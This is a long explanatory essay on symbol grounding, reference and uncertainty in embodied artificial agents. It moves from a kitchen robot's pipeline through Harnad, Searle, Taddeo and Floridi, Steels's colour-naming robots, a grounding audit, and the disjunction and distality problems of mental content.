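# Symbol grounding, reference and uncertainty in embodied artificial agents

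## What stands between an artificial agent and the world it acts in?

An embodied agent is a system that senses and acts in a physical or simulated environment through a body. Examples include warehouse robots, self-driving cars and simulated arms in physics engines. Such a system can sense the world only through its sensors and act on it only through its actuators (the motors and grippers that move things), but the instructions people give it are about objects such as mugs, doors and pedestrians. Philosophers have asked how anything inside a machine can be about a thing outside it. Whatever the answer, engineers have had to build robots that pick up the right object and behave sensibly when their sensor data is inconclusive.

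Researchers disagree about how much of a body an embodied agent needs. Roy, Posner and colleagues (2021), in *From Machine Learning to Robotics*, define embodied intelligence as "the purposeful exchange of energy and information with a physical environment", and they count a simulated environment as physical if it enforces physical constraints. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) reserves the word "embodied" for agents that occupy space in the real world. The broader definition is more practical because researchers run many of their experiments in simulators.

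*On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems* (Quigley and Maynard, 2026) gives the example of an agent in a kitchen that is told, "Pick up the red mug to the left of the bowl." Suppose the agent is a robot with a camera, a microphone and an arm, and a bowl, a red mug, a blue mug and a kettle are on the counter.

### From light to movement

Light bounces off a mug and enters a camera, where sensor elements turn it into voltages and a converter turns the voltages into whole numbers. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the view that minds are computations, stresses that someone outside the system calibrates this converter. An engineer chose how many levels of brightness it would distinguish. The output is an array of pixels. At a modest resolution of 640 by 480, with three colour values per pixel, the array contains 921,600 numbers, and no single number indicates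 that a mug is present.

Vision software then finds a patch of neighbouring pixels with similar colour and a roughly cylindrical outline, and stores it as one item with measurements such as hue, width and position. This item is a percept, a piece of processed sensor data that the system treats as one thing. *Agents and Environments*, a chapter section from Poole and Mackworth's artificial intelligence textbook, uses the word more broadly, for anything the sensors deliver to the controller, including the raw pixel array. Coradeschi and Loutfi's *A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring* restricts it to a structured collection of measurements "assumed to originate from the same physical object". This assumption can fail if, for example, a red dishcloth hangs behind the red mug and the software draws one outline around both, giving the robot a single percept for two objects.

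The software then uses symbols, which are discrete tokens that a system can combine and reason with, such as words or variable names. It names the red patch `mug-1` and the round one `bowl-1`, and records statements about them, such as `red(mug-1)` and `left_of(mug-1, bowl-1)`. To write the first statement, it needs a rule that ties the word "red" to something measurable. Coradeschi and Loutfi formalise the rule as a relation among a predicate (red), an attribute (hue) and the values of that attribute for which the predicate holds. A person or a learning process has to set those values, which determine whether an orange mug counts as red.

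Meanwhile, a speech recogniser turns the spoken command into words, and a parser turns the words into a condition to satisfy: the gripper must hold an *x* that is a mug, is red and is to the left of a bowl. Only `mug-1` fits this description. A planner, which works only on symbols, then produces the steps: move above `mug-1`, open the gripper, lower it, close it and lift.

*Bootstrapping Concept Formation in Small Neural Networks* (2021) points out that a robot that plans with symbols must translate sensor signals into symbols, and then the planner's symbols back into voltages. To act on `mug-1`, the system looks up the measured position associated with that symbol, computes joint angles and drives the motors. The resulting movement is approximate because actuators are noisy and slow. *Agents and Environments* gives the example of a robot commanded to travel due east at one metre per second,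 which may move only roughly in that direction and at roughly that speed. If the gripper closes a few millimetres off, the mug tips over, and the robot finds out from the next image, if at all.

Many newer robots don't have these separate stages. A vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements, does the whole job in one pass, without a variable named `mug-1`. But the words of the command are still symbols, and something inside the network has to track the mug if the arm is to reach it, so the staged robot remains a fair guide to what the network has to do.

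### The interface and the hidden state

Theorists compress all of this into very little. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, give a minimal version. The agent-environment interface is a pair of finite sets, 𝒜 and 𝒪, with at least two members each. Members of 𝒜 are actions and members of 𝒪 are observations. A history is a sequence in which the two alternate. Agent and environment are then two functions:

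- an agent λ takes any history that ends in an observation and returns a probability distribution over 𝒜;
- an environment *e* takes any history that ends in an action and returns a probability distribution over 𝒪.

For the kitchen robot, one observation could be a camera frame together with a sound sample and the current joint readings, and one action could be a setting for every motor voltage. With 256 levels per colour value, there are 256 to the power of 921,600 possible camera frames, but the set is still finite, which is all the definition requires. The two functions are also symmetric, in that swapping 𝒜 and 𝒪 turns every agent into an environment, as Abel and colleagues remark.

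This scheme does not represent the robot's body separately. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, anything the agent cannot change at will is usually treated as part of the environment, including the robot's arm, camera and battery. Martin (2022), in *Time to Take Embodiment Seriously*, locates the body in two parts of the formalism, the dynamics, through properties such as mass and material, and the make-up of the interface. Engineers have some freedom in where they draw the boundary between agent and environment. They can put it at the pixels, so that observations are raw frames, or further in, so that observations are labelled percepts.

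To represent the kitchen itself, roboticists add a set of states to the two sets of signals. A state describes everything that matters for what happens next, including where each mug stands, whether it is full, and how the robot's own joints are bent. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) makes clear that the joints are part of the state. A robot can be wrong about the position of its own arm, just as it can about a mug. In the simplest model, the Markov decision process, the agent reads the state directly. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes such an agent as having complete and perfect perceptual abilities, and then drops that assumption.

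In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent never sees the state of the world. At each step the agent acts, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The agent earns a reward, then receives an observation whose probability depends on the action and the new state.

Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building, where a T-junction sometimes looks like an L-junction. A robot that maps its latest observation straight to an action will do the same thing in every place that looks the same. It does better if it keeps track of its history, which it can do compactly with a belief state, a probability distribution over the situations it might be in that it revises after every action and observation. In the kitchen, a full mug and an empty one can produce the same image from a low camera angle,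 so the robot may do well to lift the mug a centimetre and feel its weight before swinging its arm. Similarly, Lauri and colleagues describe a robot that must push an irregular object into position and uses its first few pushes to find the centre of mass. Such cases are normal in the field, since a robot in a human environment almost never has full access to the state (*Generalized Object Search*, 2023).

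### Symbolisation, reference and uncertainty

The path from light to movement raises three questions that writers often run together.

Symbolisation, the conversion of a continuous signal into discrete symbols, has workable technical solutions. *From Continuous Observations to Symbolic Concepts* describes one by Konidaris and colleagues, who used a classifier to identify sets of low-level states in a continuous environment and assigned a propositional symbol to each set. A planner could then reason with the symbols, and the system could translate the plan back into states to reach. They later replaced the sets with probability distributions because high-level steps do not always succeed.

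Reference is the relation between a symbol or inner state and the thing in the world it is about, called its referent. What makes `mug-1` stand for this mug rather than the red patch in the image, the side of the mug that faces the camera, or whatever red cylinder occupies that spot? Usually these are all present together, so the robot picks up the mug whichever one is the referent. But if someone swaps the mug overnight for another of the same make, either `mug-1` now stands for the new mug or the robot is mistaken about which mug it sees, and we can't determine which by examining the symbol alone.

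A good classifier does not answer that question, so several authors separate classification from meaning. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) distinguishes Barsalou's transduction problem, how perceptual experience turns into arbitrary symbols, from Harnad's symbol grounding problem, how symbols could mean something to the machine itself. *From Maps to Metabolism* goes further. Drawing on the philosopher Ernst Cassirer, it argues that a sensor and converter produce only signals, and that no amount of causal structure will turn signals into symbols. On that usage, the kitchen robot has no symbols at all. I think this builds too much into the definition of a symbol.

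Defining a symbol as something already linked to the world would settle the dispute in advance. *Symbol Emergence in Cognitive Developmental Systems* (2018) quotes an older, neutral definition from computing, in which symbols are physical patterns that can occur as components of larger expressions. The survey objects that such a symbol can exist without any explicit link to the real world. That is true, and it is a good reason to ask about the link separately.

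Grounding is whatever connects a symbol or inner state to its referent without relying on an outside interpreter. The symbol `mug-1` is not grounded merely because a programmer who reads it knows what it stands for. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) criticizes classical AI for leaving all the grounding to the system's designer. Quigley and Maynard treat grounding as a matter of degree and ask for more than a connection. In their view, the mechanisms should be inside the agent, the resulting meanings should match the intended ones, and the match should exist because it brought success at the task. They would also check whether the meanings still apply when the lighting changes, and whether an agent that learned "left of" and "behind" separately can interpret "the red mug behind the bowl".

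Uncertainty concerns what the signal leaves open. It is a separate problem from reference, because either can be resolved without the other. A simulator can give a program the complete state of a virtual kitchen, leaving no doubt about where things are, without settling what the program's tokens stand for. A designer can specify that `mug-1` stands for the mug on the counter without learning whether there is coffee in it.

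### What the designer supplies

Of symbolisation, reference and uncertainty, only uncertainty has a place in the formal definitions. Abel and colleagues start from the pair of sets and define everything else relative to it. Suppose someone gives each observation a new, unique name at random and rewrites the agent and the environment to match. Every probability stays the same. The definitions depend on which observations differ from one another, not on what they are observations *of*, so reference never comes up. Symbolisation is also absent, wherever the engineer draws the agent's boundary. If the agent receives percepts, vision software has already done the symbolising. If it receives pixels, symbolisation happens somewhere inside λ, and the definition constrains only what goes into λ and what comes out.

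The states in a planning model describe mugs only because a person wrote them that way. Kaelbling and colleagues pose the planning problem for an agent that already has a complete and correct model of the world. In practice, according to Lauri and colleagues, a domain expert specifies the model or the system learns it from data before planning starts. The belief state then assigns probabilities to the model's possible states. It can represent uncertainty about whether the mug is to the left of the bowl, but not about whether "mug", as used in the state descriptions, refers to mugs.

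Martin writes that roboticists mostly treat the observation and action streams as fixed, something a human specifies and provides to the agent. *DREAM Architecture* (2020) makes the same point about state and action spaces, and *Discovering Latent States for Model Learning* (2016) adds that a designer who defines a compact state space has given the robot part of the solution before it starts learning. *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) addresses the issue most explicitly. It acknowledges that its formalism had assumed an environment that delivers ready-made observations, then adds a layer called the Body, which turns raw signals into structured ones. This layer adds two functions, one for states and one for actions, but the paper gives no equations specifying what either must do, and learning inside the agent is unchanged.

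The framework's independence from the body is also its appeal. An algorithm that needs only two sets will run on any body that supplies them. The survey by Lauri and colleagues covers applications of the same framework to navigation, autonomous driving, target search, grasping, human-robot interaction and teams of robots, and a faster planning method may help in all six. If the kitchen robot gets a second camera, its 𝒪 changes and it probably needs some retraining, but the existing proofs still hold. Even Martin, who thinks the field neglects the body, wants body-agnostic algorithms, because a robot with a long working life will go through upgrades and breakdowns that change its stream of experience.

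The omission is a useful abstraction, and critics who consider it dangerous have to show that the omitted part fails in ways that matter. Some drawbacks are already clear. Roy and colleagues report that most working embodied agents rely on hand-coded abstractions, and that even careful ones are brittle when the world changes. A proof that the robot's plan is optimal also applies only to the model. If the model's "mug" covers every red cylinder within reach, the robot may follow an optimal plan and pick up a candle instead of a mug.

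## How could a machine's symbols mean something to the machine itself?

The kitchen robot can store `red(mug-1)`, match it to a spoken command and plan with it, and none of these steps depends on whether "red" means red. The psychologist Stevan Harnad named this difficulty the symbol grounding problem. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he asked how the interpretation of a system's symbols could be intrinsic to the system rather than borrowed from the people who use it.

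### Searle's room and Harnad's dictionary

Harnad starts from a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a room and receives strings of Chinese characters. He follows a rulebook that specifies which characters to send back based only on the characters' shapes. Suppose his replies are so good that nobody outside can tell them from a Chinese speaker's, even over a lifetime of testing. Searle still doesn't understand Chinese. But he has done everything a computer running the same program would do, so running the program can't be enough for understanding.

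Critics often reply that the whole system might understand Chinese even though the person inside it does not. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, accepts that the person's lack of understanding doesn't prove that the system lacks it too. But he thinks we still need to explain how a system can understand when the part that manipulates its symbols doesn't. Searle did not think cameras and microphones would help, because they would only deliver more Chinese characters to the room.

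Harnad's example is a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a second language from this book alone looks up one string of characters, finds another, looks that one up, and so on without end. This is difficult but perhaps not hopeless, since codebreakers manage something similar with ancient scripts because they have a first language and know a good deal about the world. In the second version, the learner has no first language. Harnad considers that task impossible, and adding every book ever written in Chinese wouldn't change this.

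*Syntax semantics and symbol grounding simplified*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a detailed encyclopaedia in Linear A, an untranslated Minoan script. The encyclopaedia is close to useless by itself, but a short text in both Linear A and English would make all of it readable. So a small link can be worth more than a large amount of text. But the reader in this example already understands English. A machine without a first language would need a link to something that isn't language.

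Harnad agreed with Searle that symbol manipulation alone produces no understanding. Searle wanted to refute the claim that a computer could understand solely because it runs the right program, and he held that the "aboutness" of thought probably depends on biochemistry, as lactation does. Steels (2008) points out in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* that experiments with robots are futile if this is true. Harnad, however, wanted to find out what a designer would have to add to a symbol system. He considered grounding strictly a problem for people who build models of the mind, since an automated dictionary can do its job perfectly well with ungrounded symbols, but he suspected that robotics and machine vision would also gain from solving it.

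Defenders of purely symbolic models usually answered that symbols get their meaning when someone connects the system to the world "in the right way". Harnad replies that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem of cognition. The staged kitchen robot shows why, because it has a camera at one end and a planner at the other, and almost everything relevant to meaning is in the rule that ties "red" to a range of hues.

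### Harnad's solution, step by step

Harnad proposes a hybrid system that builds symbols from the senses. It begins with iconic representations, which are internal copies of the patterns that objects project onto the sensors. In the kitchen robot, an icon of the mug might be the patch of the image that the mug occupies. An icon preserves shape, and Harnad measures how well by how fully one could recover the original from it.

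Icons let a system discriminate, which means judging whether two inputs are the same and, if not, how much they differ. The system lays one icon over another and measures the mismatch. It doesn't need to know what either object is, so a robot could tell two mugs apart without having a category for mugs.

Identifying something means giving the same response, a name, to every member of a category. Icons can't do this because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. From directly above, a mug without a visible handle looks much like a small bowl. The system therefore has to reduce its icons to the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from things it might confuse with them. Harnad calls the result a categorical representation. A few of these filters may be innate, but evolution can't have produced one for every category, so the system has to learn most of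 them. Harnad suggests using a neural network that receives icons along with feedback about their names, and adjusts its weights until it names them correctly.

Some philosophers had argued that there are no features by which to recognize a horse, because the views of all the horses in the world have nothing in common. Harnad replied that people do tell horses from mules, so they must be using some features, and that nobody had yet searched for these with good learning methods. He was right on the practical point, since neural networks now routinely sort photographs of similar animals.

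At this stage the names are only labels. A response that reliably occurs when a horse is present is not yet the statement "this is a horse", because the system can't take the response apart or recombine it. The last step is to combine names by rule. A system that has grounded "horse" and "stripes" separately can define "zebra" as "horse" & "stripes", and the new symbol inherits its grounding from the old ones. Someone who had never seen a zebra could use this description to recognise one at first sight. Harnad thinks the rest of a language could follow in the same way, given a few logical words such as "not" and "all".

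Harnad sets two tests for such a system. To pass the formal test, it must be a symbol system, which requires among other things that explicit rules combine its tokens by shape and that the whole can be interpreted systematically. To pass the behavioural test, it must be able to discriminate, identify and describe all the things its symbols refer to. If it passes both, Harnad counts its meanings as intrinsic. This still wouldn't guarantee subjective meaning, the experience of understanding something, but Harnad thinks a system with the full range of human abilities would be as close as anyone can get.

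Harnad thinks his solution escapes Searle's argument because icons and categorical representations aren't symbols, so a person shuffling symbols would not be doing everything the system does. This is less clear for a digital robot, where the icon is an array of numbers and Searle could work through the network's arithmetic by hand. But calculation could not supply the causal chain from the mug to the array, on which Harnad's solution depends.

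### Taddeo and Floridi's condition

Fifteen years later, two philosophers reviewed eight proposed solutions, including Harnad's, and rejected all of them. Taddeo and Floridi, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, judge each proposal by what they call the zero semantical commitment condition. It has three clauses:

- (a) No innatism. Nobody may presuppose semantic resources that are already installed in the agent.
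- (b) No externalism. Nobody who already understands meanings may load semantic resources into the agent from outside.
- (c) The agent may have capacities and resources of its own, including computational, perceptual and even educational ones, and may use them through algorithms, sensors and actuators. None of them may be semantic.

The purpose is to prevent a solution from assuming what it should explain. If the problem is how an agent gets meanings from scratch, a proposal that starts with some meanings does not solve it. Taddeo and Floridi accept that the proposals they reject may work well as engineering.

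To apply the condition to Harnad's proposal, Taddeo and Floridi imagine an agent called PERC that has a video camera and no semantic resources. PERC forms icons from its camera images, extracts the features they share, and arrives at a category such as "quadruped animal". If PERC's network learned under supervision, a person chose the training images and corrected the answers, so the category came from that person, which violates clause (b). If the network learned without supervision, it looked for structure in the images by itself, but Taddeo and Floridi argue that it still needed built-in biases and feature detectors to reach the desired grouping. Someone also had to check afterwards whether the grouping made sense.

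They consider a solution that they trace to the philosopher George Berkeley, in which PERC might do without general categories and let one particular horse stand for all horses. But something must first have grouped the horses into a class and picked out this one. And if the chosen horse is white and has four legs, something must also determine that it represents other things because they have four legs, not because they are white.

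The case against supervised learning is convincing if we accept the condition, because Harnad's network needs feedback about names, and in an artificial agent a person usually provides it. The case against unsupervised learning is weaker, because a researcher who inspects a finished grouping doesn't change what PERC has learned. Built-in biases are harder to classify. A tendency to group images by similarity of outline looks like a perceptual capacity, which clause (c) permits, yet Taddeo and Floridi count such biases as semantic help. The three clauses don't define the boundary between a capacity and a semantic resource, so a strict reader can reject any agent that learns one category rather than another.

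### Meanings made from actions

Two years after their review, Taddeo and Floridi proposed their own solution in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*. In their action-based semantics, the first meanings of an agent's symbols are the internal states that its own actions put it in. The agent gets these states by acting, so nobody has to give it any meanings.

Their agent consists of two machines. Machine 1 moves and senses, and each kind of interaction with the environment, *e*, puts it into a corresponding state, S = *f*(*e*). Machine 2 has no direct contact with the environment. It reads only Machine 1's states, and does so coarsely, so "turn left by 32 degrees" may arrive simply as "turn left". It then takes an unused symbol from a stock, pairs it with the state and stores the pair. Machine 2 produces the same symbol whenever it reads that state again, or a state it can't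 distinguish from the first. The symbol is thus a function of a function, *g*(*f*(*e*)).

Taddeo and Floridi's example is FOTOC, a robot that drives around a laboratory with a light sensor on each side. When FOTOC turns left, Machine 1 enters a state and Machine 2 assigns a symbol to it. If Machine 2 reads the states even more coarsely, it does not distinguish left turns from right turns and has one general symbol for turning. The hardware determines how coarse the reading is. Taddeo and Floridi insist that the symbol attaches to the turn regardless of FOTOC's purpose, whether it was avoiding an obstacle, moving at random or making a mistake.

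Machine 2 also has to reuse its symbols consistently, but a programmer who wrote in a rule requiring this might seem to break the condition. Taddeo and Floridi answer with Hebb's rule, under which connections strengthen the more often they are active together. Early agents pair states and symbols haphazardly, some pairs happen to recur, and the rule makes those pairs stable. The rule could arise through artificial evolution, in an environment where agents that follow it collect more energy. Later, agents that face predators could learn one another's symbols, because those that respond to a warning by hiding survive more often. Taddeo and Floridi present this as a hypothetical scenario, not an experiment, and argue that its possibility is enough for their purposes.

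One objection to FOTOC is that its symbols apparently can't be wrong. Theories of content, which try to explain what makes an inner state stand for one thing and not another, treat the possibility of error as a basic requirement. A mug detector that fires at a bowl, for example, should count as mistaken. But if Machine 2 produces its left-turn symbol during a right turn, FOTOC implies that the symbol meant "turning" all along, and any other apparent mistake would broaden the meaning in the same way. The theory also gives the symbols no role in what the robot does next, so it is unclear why a robot should need to ground them.

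Critics also object that the theory violates Taddeo and Floridi's own condition. The evolutionary scenario is a weak point because, in a simulation, somebody has to decide which behaviour earns energy. Taddeo and Floridi reply that the environment does the selecting, without a supervisor. But if evolution is allowed to give FOTOC useful biases, it could have given them to PERC too, and the argument against unsupervised learning is then much weaker.

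Müller goes further and argues that no agent could satisfy the condition. A symbol has meaning only if it has right and wrong uses, and nothing counts as right or wrong, or as success or failure, for a system without goals. Yet Floridi had rejected rival robots because something in them marked certain outcomes as successes. If FOTOC has goals, it got them from its designer or its ancestry, which violates the condition. If it has none, it resembles a sunflower turning towards the light, which is Taddeo and Floridi's own example of behaviour without semantic resources.

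This argument defeats the condition as it has been applied, but perhaps not every version of it. Müller points out that plants and protozoa have goals without having any semantics. A goal is then necessary for meaning but is not itself a meaning, so clause (c) could allow goals along with sensors and algorithms. The revised condition would still exclude a hand-written dictionary, and an agent might be able to meet it.

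Müller would rather give up this version of the problem. He borrows a distinction from debates about consciousness between hard and easy problems. The hard grounding problem is to explain how physics gives rise to meaning, and the easy one is to explain and reproduce the effects of meaning on an agent's behaviour. He doubts that the hard problem, which involves the experience of understanding, is well formed, and he recommends that researchers work on the easy one.

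### Robots that invent their own colour words

The roboticist Luc Steels has worked on something close to Müller's easy problem since the 1990s. On Steels's definition, a symbol is grounded if the agent has a method, such as a classifier, for deciding which objects it applies to. By that standard, Shakey, a robot from the early 1970s that could follow commands such as to go to the next room and approach a pyramid, had grounded symbols. But Steels agrees with the critics that Shakey's designers had worked out all the meanings and programmed them in. Robots that learn words from human examples do better, but people still choose the examples and supply the language. For Steels, the open question was whether robots could develop the meanings and the language themselves.

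The first large test was the Talking Heads experiment. *The Talking Heads experiment* (Steels, 2015) describes how software agents looked through movable cameras at geometric figures on a whiteboard and played games in which they referred to the figures. The experiment ran at an exhibition in Antwerp from June to October 1999 and again in Cambridge and London in early 2000. The public could log in over the internet and teach the agents new words. This access made the experiment a good test of large populations in an open-ended setting, but a poor test of autonomy, because some of the words could come from people.

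The later colour guessing game used humanoid robots about 60 centimetres tall, and no human supplied the words. Two robots walk up to a table with several colour samples on it. Each sees the samples through its own camera and extracts colour features from the image. Neither starts with any colour categories or words. One robot, picked at random, is the speaker, and a round proceeds as follows:

1. The speaker chooses one sample as its topic and looks for a category that fits this sample and none of the others. A category is a region of colour space around a typical example, or prototype.
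2. If no category singles out the topic, the speaker creates a new prototype, and in later rounds it adjusts the region's boundaries.
3. The speaker produces its word for the category. If it has none, it makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado".
4. The hearer looks up the category that it associates with the word, finds the sample that fits and points to it.
5. If this is the speaker's topic, the game is a success.

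After a success, both robots raise the score of the link between the word and the category and lower the scores of competing links. After a failure, they lower the score of the link they used. If the hearer doesn't know the word, the game fails and the hearer guesses the word's meaning from the feedback. The robots also score the categories themselves. They use successful words more often, which makes those words succeed more often, until the group settles on a common vocabulary.

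Steels reports on a population of 20 agents that took turns using the same robot bodies. As they played more games, the agents got better at singling out the topic and at communicating it, and they ended with "almost total success". Their colour categories became similar but never identical. In a comparison, agents that only had to tell the samples apart, without communicating, also succeeded, but their categories varied much more from one agent to another. Communication, and not only the shared environment, therefore made the categories more similar.

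Steels concludes that the symbol grounding problem has been solved, because the agents generate their own categories, tie them to the world through their own sensors, and negotiate their own words. The objective test is whether the agents succeed far more often than chance, since agents with uncoordinated words could only guess.

How far this is right depends on which problem one means. The experiment answers the complaint about Shakey, because nobody told the agents what "wabado" means or which colours to name. But Steels' team supplied a good deal, including the script of the game, the pointing gesture, the method for extracting colours, the form of the categories and the rule for changing scores. When a workshop participant asked what was innate, Steels named the basic machinery, such as associative memory and the ability to handle sequences. Most of this looks like the kind of resource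 clause (c) permits.

Müller questions whether success in the game is a success for the robots, since the programmers defined it. He compares the experiment to a model of lactation, which doesn't produce milk. He also cites an objection by the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo and colleagues that robots of this kind have no desires and no precarious life of their own. A robot that fails at the guessing game loses a few points on an internal score, and nothing else happens to it. Steels holds that a distinction is meaningful when it matters to the agent, as the colour of a mushroom matters to someone who might eat it. On this view, the colours the robots distinguish matter only because someone set them the task.

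On Harnad's behavioural test, the agents can discriminate and identify only colours. On his formal test, the game as described uses one word at a time, so its vocabulary is still the set of labels that Harnad found insufficient. Steels mentions other experiments that come closer, with grammar and with spatial words such as "left", in which robots had to allow for each other's point of view. The colour game shows that a group of machines can build the lower half of Harnad's scheme without a teacher, which is a substantial result but less than the paper's title claims.

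### An audit in place of a verdict

Much of this argument is about a yes-or-no question whose terms are disputed. Quigley and Maynard propose replacing that question with an audit. The auditor first specifies the context, the type of meaning at issue, the disturbances the system should withstand, and the population of cases to judge it on. The auditor then gives the system a profile on five criteria.

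- **Authenticity** comes in two strengths. In the weak form, the mechanisms that link words to meanings run inside the agent. In the strong form, the agent also acquired them through learning or evolution.
- **Preservation** is the distance between what a single word such as "mug" means in the system and what it should mean.
- **Faithfulness** has two parts. One measures the same distance for whole expressions, and the other asks whether the match exists because it helped the agent succeed.
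- **Robustness** describes how quickly interpretations drift as the light fades or the speech gets noisier.
- **Compositionality** compares the meaning of a phrase with what its parts should yield, and includes the share of new combinations that the system interprets correctly.

The second part of faithfulness needs an experiment. For some internal mechanism M, the auditor compares the agent's chance of success with M switched on and with M switched off:

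ACE(M) = E[Pr(success | M on) − Pr(success | M off)]

ACE stands for average causal effect, and E for the average over the chosen cases. If a robot fetched the right mug 90% of the time with its spatial module running and 40% of the time without it, the module's effect would be 0.5. The effect must exceed a preset threshold, and the agent must have acquired M because it improved success. A lookup table could match every intended meaning and still fail this test.

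The audit separates properties that the earlier debate treated as one. The staged kitchen robot, with its hand-set range of hues for "red", has only weak authenticity, however well it performs. A supervised PERC would fail Taddeo and Floridi's condition outright, but it could have strong authenticity, because Quigley and Maynard require the agent to have done the learning but allow it a teacher. The colour-game agents should do well on authenticity and on the causal part of faithfulness, but the game gives no evidence of compositionality. Text-only language models also get a mixed profile, and *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (Cojocariu, 2026) maintains that the grounding problem remains unsolved for them.

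Quigley and Maynard acknowledge several gaps. They set no thresholds, arguing that a medical system needs far smaller errors than a casual chatbot. Distances between meanings are fairly easy to define for objects in an image, where one can measure how much two regions overlap, but nobody agrees on how to measure them for politeness or social obligation. The causal test is hard to run on a network with billions of parameters, because it may be unclear which of them make up the mechanism for "left of", and developers rarely document why training produced it. Quigley and Maynard also leave open whether a reliable match without the right history is grounding or just a dependable coincidence, which was a large part of the dispute between Steels and his critics.

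The auditor also has to supply an intended meaning to compare the system with. Suppose the auditor writes down "mug", and in the test kitchens all the mugs, and nothing else, happen to be red cylinders. A robot whose symbol stands for mugs and one whose symbol stands for red cylinders would then get the same faithfulness score.

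## What makes an inner state stand for one thing and not another?

An auditor could also open up the robot and look at the state itself. Suppose one number in the kitchen robot's memory, R, changes from 0 to 1 whenever the red mug comes into view. Philosophers call what a state is about its content, and the natural guess is that the content of R is the mug. But other things are there every time R switches on:

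- a red, mug-shaped surface facing the camera;
- something that a gripper can lift and a person can drink from;
- a pattern of light at the lens;
- a pattern of numbers in the pixel array;
- a thing that is either a mug or a red candle, since every mug fits that description.

A grounded state has to stand for something without relying on a designer's note that "R means red mug". Shea (2018) points out in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that psychologists and neuroscientists have explained much behaviour by inner states that represent things, even though there is no agreed account of what gives those states their content.

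### Rabbits, candles and pixels

The philosopher W. V. Quine described the most general form of the problem in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist visits a people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word could also mean "undetached rabbit parts" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but would first have to translate the speaker's word for "same". If that word is translated as "belongs to the same rabbit as", then "undetached rabbit parts" still fits everything the speaker says. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right, a thesis known as the indeterminacy of reference.

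R has the same problem, because whatever links R to the mug also links it to the mug's undetached parts. The philosopher Frances Egan makes this point about cows in the comments on Gualtiero's blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, which is about whether attempts to explain content in scientific terms have failed. Dan Ryder replies there that the most natural way to explain why an object-tracking system evolved is to mention objects, just as physicists say that protons attract electrons without mentioning the protons' undetached parts. Ryder admits that this assumes some ways of dividing up the world are more natural than others. The assumption seems fair here, since anyone who rejects it has the same problem with every science.

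Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem remains even if we grant the assumption. Suppose a red candle about as tall as the mug sometimes switches R on. We would like to say that the robot has mistaken the candle for a mug, but because both mugs and candles cause R, we could also say that R means "mug or candle" and was correct both times. Unlike Quine's rabbit parts, this alternative has practical consequences, because a robot that mistakes a candle for a mug may pour coffee over the candle.

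Something that an inner state doesn't stand for can sometimes activate it without any error. If someone says "fetch the red mug" while the camera faces a wall, R might switch on so that the planner can use it. Similarly, the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" can make a person think of dogs. Nobody has made a mistake, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* observe, but a theory still has to explain why the thought is about dogs and not the question.

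The distance problem arises because a chain of causes runs from the mug through the light and the pixels to R. The later links are usually more reliable causes of R than the mug is, so it is unclear why R should be about the mug rather than one of them. Even if R is about the mug, it could represent it as a mug, as a red thing or as a small solid object. Shea calls this the qua problem.

### Causes and correlations

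The simplest answer is that R stands for whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) discusses a "crude causal theory", on which R represents mugs if and only if mugs always cause it. This theory fails because it leaves R unable to misrepresent anything. If a candle causes R, mugs are no longer the only cause, so the content has to widen to "mug or candle", much as FOTOC's left-turn symbol would widen to "turning".

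This is a serious defect because we use misrepresentation to explain failure. Shea describes a simple machine that moves along a line towards a target. A register tracks the machine's position, and the machine subtracts the register's value from a fixed target value and drives its wheels until the difference is zero. If the register reads three centimetres too high, the machine will stop three centimetres short. The error explains both the miss and its size. If the register's content widened to include whatever position the machine was in, we would lose that explanation.

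Correlation fails for the same reason. R raises the probability that a mug is in view, but also that a candle is in view, that the pixels have a certain pattern and that the kitchen light is on. These correlations all hold whether a mug or a candle switched R on this time. A correlation can't be false, however weak it is, so a theory of error needs some reason to prefer one correlation to the others.

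Perhaps the probabilities could supply one. Suppose R switches on in 90 of the 120 times the robot sees the mug, and in 10 of the 40 times it sees the candle. Nothing else switches R on, and R switches on exactly when the pixels have a certain pattern.

| Candidate content | Probability of the candidate, given R | Probability of R, given the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Mug | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Mug or candle | 1.00 | 0.625 |
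| Pixel pattern | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If R stands for whatever is most probable when R is on, the mug loses to "mug or candle". It can never beat it, because a disjunction is at least as probable as each of its parts. If R stands instead for whatever makes R most probable, the mug beats the disjunction but loses to the pixel pattern. This too holds in general. The mug affects R only through the pixels, so

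P(R | mug) = P(R | pattern) × P(pattern | mug) + P(R | no pattern) × P(no pattern | mug)

The right-hand side is a weighted average of P(R | pattern) and P(R | no pattern), so it can't be higher than the larger of the two.

In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober examined eight basic theories that use only probabilities and facts about what can cause the state, along with 240 combinations of those theories. Some can handle the disjunction problem and some the distance problem, but none can handle both. The test was lenient, since a theory passed if it gave the right answer for at least one assignment of probabilities, however unrealistic. Roche and Sober still see some promise in one further response, but their result is a good reason to look for something beyond probabilities and causal facts.

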